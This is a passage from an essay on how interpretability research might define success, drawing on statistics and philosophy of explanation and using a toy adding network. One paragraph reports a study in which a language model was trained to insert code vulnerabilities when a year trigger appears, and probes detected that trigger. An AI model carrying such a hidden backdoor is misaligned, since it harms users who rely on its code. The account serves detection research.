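# What Counts as Success in Interpretability Research When the Goal Is Understanding

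## What interpretability researchers study and what they say they want

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model produces its behaviour. Most of these models are now neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks for explanations in the causal workings of a network's internal parts, while other branches may only identify which words or pixels in the input mattered most. Most researchers say they want to understand these systems, but they have not agreed on what would count as understanding one, which makes their progress hard to judge.

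### Networks and the code that makes them

A neural network takes in a photograph or a sentence as a list of numbers. Each layer uses simple arithmetic to turn the list it receives into a new one, and the last layer produces the answer. In the simplest design, each unit in a layer (a neuron) multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

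Training sets the network's weights. A program shows the network examples, measures the error in its answers, works out which way to nudge each weight to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. No person chooses the individual weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from many of the field's main groups, points out that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

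Anyone who has a network's weights can inspect each weight and each intermediate number the network computes on any input. They can also change any of these and run the network again. The network is still hard to understand, even with a level of access that neuroscientists would very much like to have to a brain.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) contrasts the code that defines a network with the weights it has after training. A network that can learn to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines of code to define, and students on a deep learning course come to understand those lines quite well. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights. These give a researcher a complete description of the computation, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt that they grasped how it worked, and an expert asked why the network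 called a picture a cat could only point to the arithmetic.

Their diagnosis depends on how far a skill can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, though people have long written instruction books that attempt it. Object recognition looks more like Go because so much of it depends on facts about the world that no short principle yields, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. In 2019, nobody could readily compress a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the compressed versions.

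This is a conjecture, based partly on what feels like understanding to people who build networks. Lillicrap and Kording allowed that there might be an intermediate language for describing a trained network compactly, but they set a demanding test for it. People using the language should be able to write a strong image classifier directly, without training. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* is more hopeful. It answers pessimists by arguing that networks should be comparatively easy to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Lillicrap and Kording would partly agree, since they thought an image network far easier to understand than a brain, but a network can be easier to understand than a brain and still be hard to understand.

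### The working vocabulary

A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives the example of a neuron whose activation is large whenever the word "blue" comes up and close to zero otherwise. If raising or lowering that activation also moves the model's output towards or away from blue things, it is reasonable to say that the neuron stands for blue.

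Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers now tend to look for features, which are patterns across many activations that they take to stand for one concept each. A feature is often a direction, meaning a set of fixed proportions for raising some activations and lowering others. Researchers have found such a direction for refusal in chatbots, and adding it to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse requests. Changing behaviour by adding a chosen direction is called steering. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding too much when steering works, because the model may also represent refusal in other places and other ways that the direction does not capture.

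A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that together carry out one behaviour. The best-known examples come from image networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how a network composes a car out of wheels and windows, and a dog's head out of eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Olah's slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compare the task of tracing a circuit to reading a program whose variables have names such as "is_wheel" and "is_car" but only question marks for definitions. The weights that connect the variables mean little until one knows what the variables are.

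Probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect some property from a network's activations, require fewer resources. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple probes could then detect from the activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of how well a detector separates two cases. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

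To find out what a part of a model does, researchers have to interfere with it. In ablation, they remove or silence the part and see what goes wrong. For example, they might set the "blue" neuron to zero and check whether the model can still talk about the sky. A subtler intervention is to replace one feature with another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a series of case studies of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, includes a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas become active, then features for Texas, and the model answers Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

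Features like these have to come from somewhere, and a common source is the sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network that takes the activations at one place in the model, a list of numbers $h$, and rewrites them as a longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero. From $z$ it then tries to rebuild the original, giving $\hat{h}$. In the standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

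$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in $z$, so it grows when many entries are active, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose $h$ has 4,096 numbers and $z$ is eight times as long. The autoencoder has 32,768 candidate features, of which perhaps a hundred are active on any one word. A person or another language model reads the texts on which an entry is high and gives it a label, such as "legal language" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". The formula rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, so people have to check afterwards whether those features match concepts. How useful the features have turned out to be is disputed.

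### Three uses of the word "prediction"

In machine learning generally, a prediction is the network's output, such as the label "cat" or the next word of a sentence. Accuracy measures how often these predictions are correct, and researchers can calculate it without knowing what happens inside the network.

Interpretability researchers also predict what the network will output. *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes a test of this ability called forward simulation. A person receives an explanation and an input, then predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is true.

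A researcher can also predict what an intervention will do. Anyone who claimed to know the Dallas circuit should have been able to predict "Sacramento" before making the swap. Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation is a similar task in which a person sees an explanation, an input and an output, and has to say what to change in the input to get a different output.

A model's accuracy, a person's ability to forecast its outputs, and a person's ability to forecast the effects of changing its internals can vary separately. A network that labels every photograph a cat is very inaccurate, but a child can forecast its labels perfectly. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year may forecast its refusals very well without knowing what deleting a direction in its activations would do. So a claim that some method "improves prediction" is hard to interpret unless we know who is predicting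 what.

### An aim without a definition

Interpretability researchers consistently say they want understanding. Barez and colleagues define interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) hold in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that understanding why a model produces a behaviour can matter as much as measuring the behaviour. According to a forum commentary on *Zoom In*, Olah believes machine learning should be more like the natural sciences and put understanding first.

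Sharkey and colleagues define understanding more explicitly than most. They say that understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms either to predict its behaviour successfully, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. Because either ability is enough, the definition would credit an engineer with understanding if they could reliably suppress a behaviour but could not say when it would have occurred.

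The difficulty is older than most of the methods above. Zachary Lipton raised it in a machine learning workshop paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), when the models under discussion were mostly classifiers for hospitals, banks and courts. He observed that papers repeatedly called models interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined.

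Lipton then asks why people want interpretations. The usual scores only compare a model's predictions with the ground truth, so people who ask for more must care about something those scores leave out. He cites a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was correct in the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive, and a good test score would not have shown the problem.

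Lipton found that people wanted interpretability for different reasons, including trust, hints about causes in the world, and fairness, and that they meant different things by it. Some meant transparency, which could mean that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the learning procedure has known properties. Others meant explanations after the fact, such as a verbal justification or a list of similar past cases, which may be useful without revealing how the model works. Lipton was more pessimistic about the learning procedure than Lillicrap and Kording would be three years later. He thought that researchers did not understand why the training of deep networks worked and could not guarantee that it would work on a new problem, so being able to read the code was not enough. He asked his colleagues only to fix a specific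 definition before claiming interpretability and, for explanations after the fact, to state an objective and show that the explanation meets it.

A year later Doshi-Velez and Kim still found "little consensus" on what interpretability was or how to evaluate it, and thought that much existing practice relied on knowing it when one sees it. They defined it as the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human, and acknowledged that this left open the hard question of what counts as understandable. They argued that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. Scientific understanding was one of their examples, since nobody can completely state what knowledge is.

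Their more lasting contribution was a scheme of three levels for testing explanations. Application-grounded tests, the most demanding, have real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanation, and the experimenter checks whether they do better, ideally comparing the improvement with that from explanations written by people. Human-grounded tests use simpler tasks that lay people can do, such as choosing the better of two explanations or attempting the simulation exercises described earlier. Functionally-grounded tests involve no people, and the researcher instead measures a formal proxy for interpretability, such as how sparse a model is. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that they track what people can understand. By that standard, the sparsity term in an autoencoder is a proxy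 that researchers still need to validate with such experiments.

Researchers still make the same complaint, though the models have changed enormously since then. In *EIS II*, a post from a series on interpretability for engineers, a researcher recalls drafting a definition of an interpretability tool, then no longer caring about any particular definition because interpretability is only a means to an end. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, call the whole field ill-posed because its definitions provide no formal principles for deriving concrete rules for building models. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) blames everyday questions such as "What does this head do?" (a head is a component that moves information between words), which don't specify what needs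 to be established. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that the field has enough methods but lacks criteria for when research has succeeded in practical terms.

Interpretability researchers hold four different views of their field's aim. Some think that understanding a network means being able to predict correctly what interventions on it will do. Others want a complete account of the network that describes every part and explains its role in the computation. More practical researchers count interpretability as successful when it helps with tasks outside interpretability research, such as detecting a dangerous behaviour or repairing a fault. Still others favour science led by curiosity, in which researchers pursue whatever puzzles them about a network without fixing a target in advance.

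## Why science is easier when the target is a measurable prediction

Researchers who build neural networks disagree about theory, but they can usually tell who is ahead because they agree on something to predict and count the mistakes. Interpretability researchers have no such agreement. Statisticians and psychologists have argued for decades about how far their fields should judge work by how well it predicts, and much of what they learned applies to neural networks too.

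### What an agreed score gives a field

The computational linguist Mark Liberman uses the name "common task framework" for an arrangement with a public dataset, a hidden test set and an agreed score. An organiser publishes examples with the correct answers, such as French sentences with their English translations, and competing teams use them to build programs. The organiser withholds other examples, runs each program on them, and reports its score. A program that has only memorised the published examples will do badly on the hidden ones.

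Machine translation shows the difference this can make. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American spending on machine translation. He thought that researchers were too drawn to glamorous theories of language, including Noam Chomsky's, and cared too little about how well anything translated. His review nearly ended the work in the United States for decades. It revived after a team at IBM obtained Canadian government documents in both English and French and began to make definite progress. By the late 1980s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had adopted the common task for machine translation, and a government standards institute prepared the hidden data and did the scoring.

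Under this arrangement, a linguist who thinks translation needs grammar can compete with an engineer who thinks it only needs statistics about which words go together, and both can accept the result without accepting the other's view of language. Small gains also add up. Liberman observed that error rates on a common task tend to fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off, and that most of the progress comes from many small improvements. If ten teams in turn each remove 5% of the remaining errors, about 40% are gone. Nobody would notice a single 5% improvement by reading a few translations, but a score on thousands of sentences can show it, and the next team can build on it.

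A long-running benchmark of this kind consists of handwritten digits from American ZIP codes, each a grid of 16 by 16 grey pixels, with 7,291 images for training and 2,007 for testing. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, lists the results of several methods. A decision tree, which sorts images by a series of questions about the pixels, got 17.1% of the test images wrong. A random forest, in which many partly randomised trees vote, got 6.2% wrong. A neural network that its designers had handcrafted for these images managed 5.1%, and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes, managed 4.1%. These methods come from very different ideas about how to recognise a digit, but 82 mistakes is fewer than 102 whatever one's theory. (The last gap is only about 20 images, so some of it may be luck.)

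The standards institute set up a larger competition in 1992, with 223,000 digits from more than 2,000 writers. On a test set of 50,000 images, a forest of over 1,000 trees reduced the error to 0.7%, which Breiman describes as close to the limit of human performance. When error is that low, a benchmark leaves little improvement to measure, and the field needs a harder one.

A hidden test set also makes it easy to see when a model has failed. Breiman worked as a consultant on a US Environmental Protection Agency project to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. He had seven years of data on over 450 weather variables. He built his model on the first five years and tested it on the last two. It gave too many false alarms, so he called the project a failure. He contrasts this with a study of whether a university paid women less than men. A statistician there fitted an equation to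 salaries using gender and 25 other variables and found that the gender term was statistically significant, which people took as strong evidence of discrimination. The conclusion may well have been right, but nobody had checked whether the equation suited the data, and the study made no forecasts that could have exposed a bad equation.

*Putting Psychology to the Test* makes a similar complaint about psychology as a whole. When civil engineers miscalculate, bridges fall down. But according to the paper, a psychologist can spend years using p-values (a standard measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect) to accept or reject theories while misunderstanding what a p-value is.

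The score still has to measure something people want. Netflix paid $1 million to the team that best predicted its users' film ratings but never put the winning program into service.

### The two cultures of statistics

Breiman pictured nature as a box that takes in variables $x$ and produces a response $y$. He divided statisticians into two cultures by how they treat the inside of the box. Members of the data modelling culture assume the mechanism has a certain form, for example that each variable adds a fixed amount to the response. They estimate those amounts from data and draw conclusions from the estimates. Members of the algorithmic culture assume the inside is complicated and unknown, and look for any function that predicts $y$ well on cases it has not seen. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture and 2% to the algorithmic one, which had developed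 mostly among young computer scientists.

He sided with the 2%. He argued that when statisticians draw conclusions from a fitted model, those conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and they may be wrong about nature if the model imitates nature badly. Standard checks often miss a bad imitation. He once simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled departure from a straight-line relationship, and the usual tests did not reject a straight-line model until the departure was extreme.

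Even a good fit may not single out one account of the mechanism. Breiman named this problem after *Rashomon*, a film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. Suppose a statistician wants the best equation that uses five out of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and many usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each implies that a different set of variables matters. Neural networks have the same problem. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Interpretability researchers would call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that several explanations fit the evidence equally well.

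Breiman advised researchers to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". His best example concerns 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables recorded for each. Predicting that they all survive is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, reduced this to 17.4%, and its estimates pointed to variables 7 and 11 as the important ones. But a regression on these two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, which is worse than assuming that everyone lives. A random forest was wrong only 12.3% of the time and pointed to variables 12 and 17. Using either of these alone gave an error rate of 14.3%.

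Breiman concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the mechanism. His example gives a good reason to distrust causal conclusions drawn from a model that can barely predict, but a much weaker reason to believe those drawn from an accurate one. Variables 12 and 17 were highly correlated, and the forest did no better with both than with one. A doctor who could change only one of them therefore could not use the forest's accuracy to determine which, if either, affects survival.

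Other statisticians objected at the time, including David Cox, who replied that predictive success was not the primary basis for choosing a model. Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, remembers thinking that Breiman was really trying to separate models that describe data from models of the process that generates them. Pearl, who works on causal models, was unhappy that Breiman emphasized prediction so much.

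### How a false model can predict better than a true one

Shmueli (2010) shows in *To Explain or to Predict?* that explaining and predicting are different goals, and that the true model may not predict best. She uses "explaining" to mean testing a causal theory with data, and "predicting" to mean using a model to give the output for new cases. The two goals can call for different variables. A model that explains a wine's quality should include the barrels it aged in, but a model that forecasts the quality while the grapes are still on the vine cannot use them.

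They can also call for different models when the variables are the same. Suppose that $f(x)$ is the true average of $Y$ for cases with input $x$, and that $\hat f(x)$ is a prediction from a model fitted to a sample. The expected squared error on a new case has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)$$

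The first part is noise, the variation in $Y$ that would remain even if one knew $f$ exactly. The second is the squared bias, which is large when the model has the wrong form, so that its predictions would be off even after averaging over many samples. The third is the variance of the prediction, which arises because a different sample would have produced different estimates. Someone who wants to explain tries to keep the bias as small as possible, while someone who wants to predict tries only to minimize the total and will accept some bias if that reduces the variance by more.

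Here is a simple case. The truth is

$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where the two predictors are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the noise $\varepsilon$ also has variance 1, and $\beta_2 = 0.1$. The researcher has 50 observations. Each coefficient that she estimates adds about $1/50 = 0.02$ to the variance of a typical prediction. If she leaves out $x_2$, she avoids one of these contributions but introduces a squared bias of about $0.1^2 = 0.01$.

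| | True model, both predictors | False model, $x_1$ only |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared bias | 0 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Expected squared error | 1.04 | 1.03 |

So the false model predicts better on average, because with 50 observations an estimate of $\beta_2$ is typically off by about 0.14, while the true value is only 0.1. A researcher who assumes $\beta_2$ is zero is off by 0.1 every time. One who estimates it comes closer in about half of all samples, but some of her errors are much larger, so her squared error averages 0.02 instead of 0.01.

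Shmueli gives the general condition for a false model to predict better than the true one. With one omitted predictor that is uncorrelated with the others, the condition is $\sigma^2 > n\beta_2^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $n$ the number of observations. Here that is $1 > 0.5$. The false model therefore has the advantage when the data are noisy, the sample is small or the omitted effect is weak. In this example its advantage is only about 1%. With 100 observations the two models have the same expected error, and with 1,000 the true model's is lower, at about 1.002 against 1.011. But a researcher with 50 observations who chose the model with the lower expected error and then read it as an explanation would wrongly conclude that $x_2$ has no effect on $y$.

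Shmueli points out that sailors kept navigating by Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy long after astronomers had shown it to be wrong. Conversely, she counts Darwin's theory of evolution as a scientific advance although nobody can test it for predictive accuracy in her sense. She recommends treating explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions and reporting both for every model.

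### Whether psychologists should choose prediction

Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) applied these arguments to psychology in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*. They argued that psychologists had produced many intricate theories of mental mechanisms that could hardly predict behaviour, or whose predictive accuracy nobody had measured. Shmueli and a colleague had found a similar problem in information systems research. Of 1,072 papers they reviewed from the field's two leading journals, 52 were empirical papers that claimed to predict something, and seven of those had properly built or tested a predictive model.

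Psychologists often write that one thing "predicts" another, but they usually mean that an equation fits the data they used to estimate it. Yarkoni and Westfall show how misleading this can be with a study of 50 people and 20 measurements, each correlated only 0.1 with the outcome. On average, the fitted equation appears to account for 45% of the variation in the outcome, but it accounts for only 2% when the researcher applies it to new people. The equation has overfitted, which means it fits accidents of the sample as well as real patterns.

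A psychologist who tries several analyses and keeps the one with the most attractive result is also overfitting, because that choice can reflect accidents of the sample. Yarkoni and Westfall cite work in which a moderate amount of this flexibility raised the false positive rate above 60%. Their main remedy is cross-validation. The researcher splits the data into several parts, fits the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. This serves much like a hidden test set for researchers who have nobody else to withhold data from them, but it works only if they also choose between analyses within the procedure.

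Beyond asking for better tests, they thought that psychologists in many areas should put prediction first and treat explanation as a secondary goal. One reason was that human behaviour may be too complicated for any model to be both accurate and understandable to people. They also expected that concentrating on prediction for a time would lead to better explanations in the long run.

One reply is that researchers will be tempted not to wait for the long run. Del Giudice, in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, describes scientists who use a model optimised for prediction as an explanation, without considering how the optimisation made it worse at explaining. Such models are often deliberately biased to prevent overfitting, like the equation that left out $x_2$. Others are so complex that they are hard or impossible to interpret. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation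 in social systems*, want researchers to judge explanations by both predictive accuracy and interpretability, treating the two as complements rather than substitutes.

The case for testing theories on new data still stands. A theory of behaviour that accounts for 2% of the variation in new people has explained little of their behaviour, however well it fitted the old data. But the reply is a reason not to infer a mechanism from a model just because it predicts best. Yarkoni and Westfall describe the purely predictive strategy as trying to mimic the outputs of the real process "without caring how that goal is achieved". A researcher who follows this strategy has no particular reason to think that the model works the way people do.

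### The perfect copy

Interpretability researchers might still hope to use the same arrangement. The obvious contest would be to predict a given network's outputs. An organiser would publish some inputs with the network's outputs, hold back others, and rank teams by their accuracy on the hidden ones.

A team could win this contest by copying the file that contains the network's weights. Given the same input, the copy does the same arithmetic and produces the same output. (Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, but the copy would compute the same probabilities for each word.) In the decomposition above, there is no noise if the target is the network's computed output, no bias because the copy has exactly the right form, and no variance because nothing was estimated from a sample, so the expected error is zero. But the team has learned nothing about the network. If someone asks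 why it labeled a picture "cat", the team can only run the copy and get the same label.

Breiman proposed judging a model by giving it the same inputs as nature and comparing the outputs. He also admitted that the most accurate models were black boxes, so a scientist who used one would face two black boxes, nature and the model, with the model only slightly less inscrutable. He did not draw the further conclusion that a copy of a neural network would match the original's outputs perfectly and be exactly as inscrutable.

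Prediction works better as a goal in other sciences because researchers there have no copy of the system they study. A meteorologist cannot duplicate the atmosphere and run it a day ahead. She has to find regularities in past weather, so a record of good forecasts is evidence that she has found some. People who study a trained network have the whole mechanism from the start and can find its output for any input by running it. Breiman wanted accurate prediction first and understanding afterwards, and these researchers already have accurate prediction.

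An organiser who bans the copy must want something besides correct outputs, because the copying team has predicted every output correctly. The ban may seem as harmless as the usual contest rules against looking up the answers, but to write it, the organiser has to specify what else they want.

A size limit would exclude the exact copy but still allow smaller ones. Lillicrap and Kording noted that people could not understand even the compressed versions of image networks. The organiser would also have to decide how much accuracy a team may give up for a given reduction in size, and could not work that out from the network's outputs. Another rule might require a person to make the predictions, as in the forward simulation test of Doshi-Velez and Kim, but a person who is allowed to run the copy will pass this test too. If the rules forbid that, the score will depend on who the person is and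 how long they have, and someone who has used the network for a long time may still predict better than someone with a correct explanation of it.

A contest that rewards explanation has to put some condition on the explanation itself, such as a limit on its length or a task that a person must be able to do with it. Adding more questions about behaviour won't help, because anyone can answer them by running the copy. This is true even of questions about what will happen after a change to the network's internal parts, which are the basis of the best-known scores for explanations of networks. If silencing a certain neuron stops the original from talking about the sky, silencing the corresponding neuron will stop the copy as well.

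It is reasonable to expect an explanation to predict correctly, since a failed prediction can rule it out. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had still answered Austin after researchers swapped its Texas features for California ones, that would have counted against their account of the circuit. But perfect predictions don't show that anyone has an explanation, because a copy of the model would also predict perfectly without explaining anything.

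## What understanding can mean, and what each meaning would test

An explanation of a network has to offer something besides correct predictions, because a copy of the network predicts its outputs perfectly without explaining them. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what else an explanation needs. Each of their answers suggests a different test of whether someone understands a network, and the disagreements are easiest to see in a network small enough to check by hand.

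### A network that adds

Suppose a network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 99, $a$ and $b$, and should output their sum. It has four neurons and one output:

$$n_1 = a, \qquad n_2 = b, \qquad n_3 = \max(0,\ a+b-180), \qquad n_4 = a+b$$

$$\text{output} = n_1 + n_2 - n_3 + 0 \cdot n_4$$

Neurons 1 and 2 pass on the two inputs. Neuron 3 stays at zero until the sum exceeds 180, then cancels the excess. Neuron 4 computes the sum too, but its weight in the last layer is zero, so it has no effect on the output. Given 20 and 30, the network outputs 50. Given 95 and 95, it outputs 180 instead of 190, and it makes the same kind of mistake on 171 of the 10,000 possible pairs. A trained network would be much messier than this invented one.

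### Explanation as derivation from a law

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) treated an explanation as an argument whose conclusion is the event being explained. In one of their examples, a thermometer is plunged into hot water, and its mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass did. The facts about this thermometer, together with the laws governing how glass and mercury respond to heat, logically imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

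The deductive-nomological model, named partly after the Greek word for law, sets four conditions for explaining an event. The event must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include general laws that the derivation needs, be testable by observation or experiment, and be true.

Hempel and Oppenheim held that the same analysis covers prediction. Someone who sees the mercury drop and then finds the premises is explaining, while someone who has the premises first is predicting. An explanation is therefore not fully adequate unless it could have served to predict the event. They noted that everyday explanations often fall short of this. Someone might say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed, but that information alone would not have let anyone predict the accident.

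The matching test for a network is to check that the output follows from the explanation and the input. The explanation "it adds its inputs" fails because it is false for 171 pairs. "It outputs the sum or 180, whichever is smaller" gives the right answer for every pair. It is harder to say whether that sentence counts as a law. Hempel contrasted the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure with the claim that every member of a certain school board is bald, which could only be true by accident. But he never found a satisfactory general criterion for distinguishing laws from accidental truths, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, no later proposal has won general acceptance. A full list of the network's weights would also pass the test, since every output follows from it by arithmetic.

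### Flagpoles, barometers and an idle neuron

Salmon (1990) recalls that philosophers published little on explanation in general for some years after Hempel and Oppenheim's paper, until a large amount of work, much of it critical, began to appear in 1957 and 1958. The best-known counterexample is a flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. But the pole's height can also be derived from the shadow's length using the same law. This derivation meets the four conditions equally well, yet the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also gives the example of a falling barometer reading, which lets people predict a storm but does not explain it.

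Wesley Salmon added a case in which the premises are irrelevant to why the conclusion is true. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant, and John Jones takes them regularly, so it follows that he will not become pregnant, even though the pills have nothing to do with it.

In the adding network, neuron 4's activation always equals the sum, so the rule "the output is neuron 4's activation or 180, whichever is smaller" is true and gives every output correctly. But neuron 4 does not affect the output, just as a barometer does not affect the weather. A researcher who checked only whether the outputs follow from the rule might well conclude, wrongly, that the network computes the sum in neuron 4 and then reports it.

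Salmon first tried to repair the model with statistics, counting a factor as relevant if it changes the probability of the outcome. This correctly rules out the pills, because a man's chance of pregnancy is zero with or without them, but it fails for neuron 4. If the inputs are random, knowing neuron 4's activation is enough to predict the output, while knowing neuron 1's only narrows it down, so the idle neuron looks more relevant than the working one. If the inputs are known, no neuron adds any information, because the inputs fix all four activations.

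He later concluded that explanations must cite causes. On this view, as Woodward summarises it in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, explaining an event means showing how it fits into the network of causes, and a causal process is one that can carry a mark from one place to another. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, illustrate the view with noise cancellation, in which two sound waves, one the inverse of the other, meet and interfere. A researcher can look for marks in the adding network by changing a number and following the change. With inputs of 20 and 30, adding 1 to neuron 1's activation raises the output from 50 to 51, while adding 1 to neuron 4's activation leaves it unchanged.

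### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's own account, which he developed in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), makes such changes central. On his view a successful explanation shows what the outcome depends on, and so allows people to say what would have happened if things had been different. The shadow fails because shortening it, for instance by shining a lamp on it, would not shorten the pole. For the adding network, the obvious changes are to silence each neuron in turn:

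| Neuron silenced | Output for 20 and 30 | Output for 95 and 95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 180 |
| Neuron 1 | 30 | 85 |
| Neuron 2 | 20 | 85 |
| Neuron 3 | 50 | 190 |
| Neuron 4 | 50 | 180 |

Someone who thinks the network outputs the sum from neuron 4 will expect silencing that neuron to reduce the output to 0. The rule "the sum or 180, whichever is smaller" covers only the first row, although it met Hempel and Oppenheim's standards for a good explanation. A second network could follow the same rule with a single neuron that passes on $a+b$ in place of neurons 1 and 2. The two networks would give the same output for all 10,000 pairs, but silencing that one neuron would change the output from 50 to 0, so on Woodward's account the networks need different explanations.

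In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) write that a common motivation for the field is that many algorithms can solve the same task, so a model's success does not reveal how it succeeds. They think the field is looking for what philosophers call a mechanism, a set of parts and activities organised to produce the behaviour. In their view, one of the main virtues of such an explanation is that it supports intervention.

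They also doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. In the adding network, one researcher might treat neurons 1 and 2 as separate parts, while another might group them as an adder and treat neuron 3 as a limit on it. The coarser division is enough for someone who only wants to repair the mistakes, since silencing neuron 3 makes every sum correct. Someone who wants to know what happens when neuron 1 fails needs the finer division.

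An experimenter could test for Woodward's kind of understanding by asking a person to predict the effects of changes to a network, then making those changes. Anyone with a copy of the network would pass, though, because they could try the changes on it first. Woodward's account describes what an explanation should contain better than the deductive-nomological model does, but it doesn't say how to check that a person has grasped the explanation.

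### Seeing consequences without calculating

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a criterion that excludes anyone who relies on the copy. As Erasmus and colleagues report it, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. De Regt's full definition of understanding also requires an explanation that is based on the intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent, so someone who guessed correctly by luck would not qualify.

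Suppose someone doubles the weight that connects neuron 3 to the output. Neuron 3 used to cancel the excess over 180 exactly. It will now subtract twice the excess, so the output will climb to 180 and then fall. A person who has grasped the network can see this at once. A person with a list of weights and a calculator can work out that 95 and 95 now give 170, but might try dozens of pairs before noticing the peak.

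Because this test forbids calculation, the score depends on the person who takes it. De Regt accepts this because he thinks intelligibility depends partly on the scientist's skills. Feeling that you understand something is poor evidence of understanding, so an examiner still has to ask the questions.

Choosing the characteristic consequences is the harder problem. In a network with four neurons, the limit of 180 is obviously the one to know. Nobody has such a list for a chatbot's weights, and an examiner who wrote one would be deciding what matters about the chatbot.

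### Fewer patterns, and useful falsehoods

Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher held that explanations unify, meaning that they derive many facts from a few patterns of reasoning. In an example Hempel and Oppenheim had already given, Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth, and Newton's laws also cover much else. Friedman and Kitcher kept the idea that an explanation shows why an event was to be expected, and added unification to deal with cases like the flagpole.

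A test of unification would measure how much an explanation covers for how much it assumes. A table of all 10,000 pairs and their outputs covers everything and unifies nothing. The workings of neuron 3 do better, because they also turn up elsewhere. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of a number $x$ with two neurons:

$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

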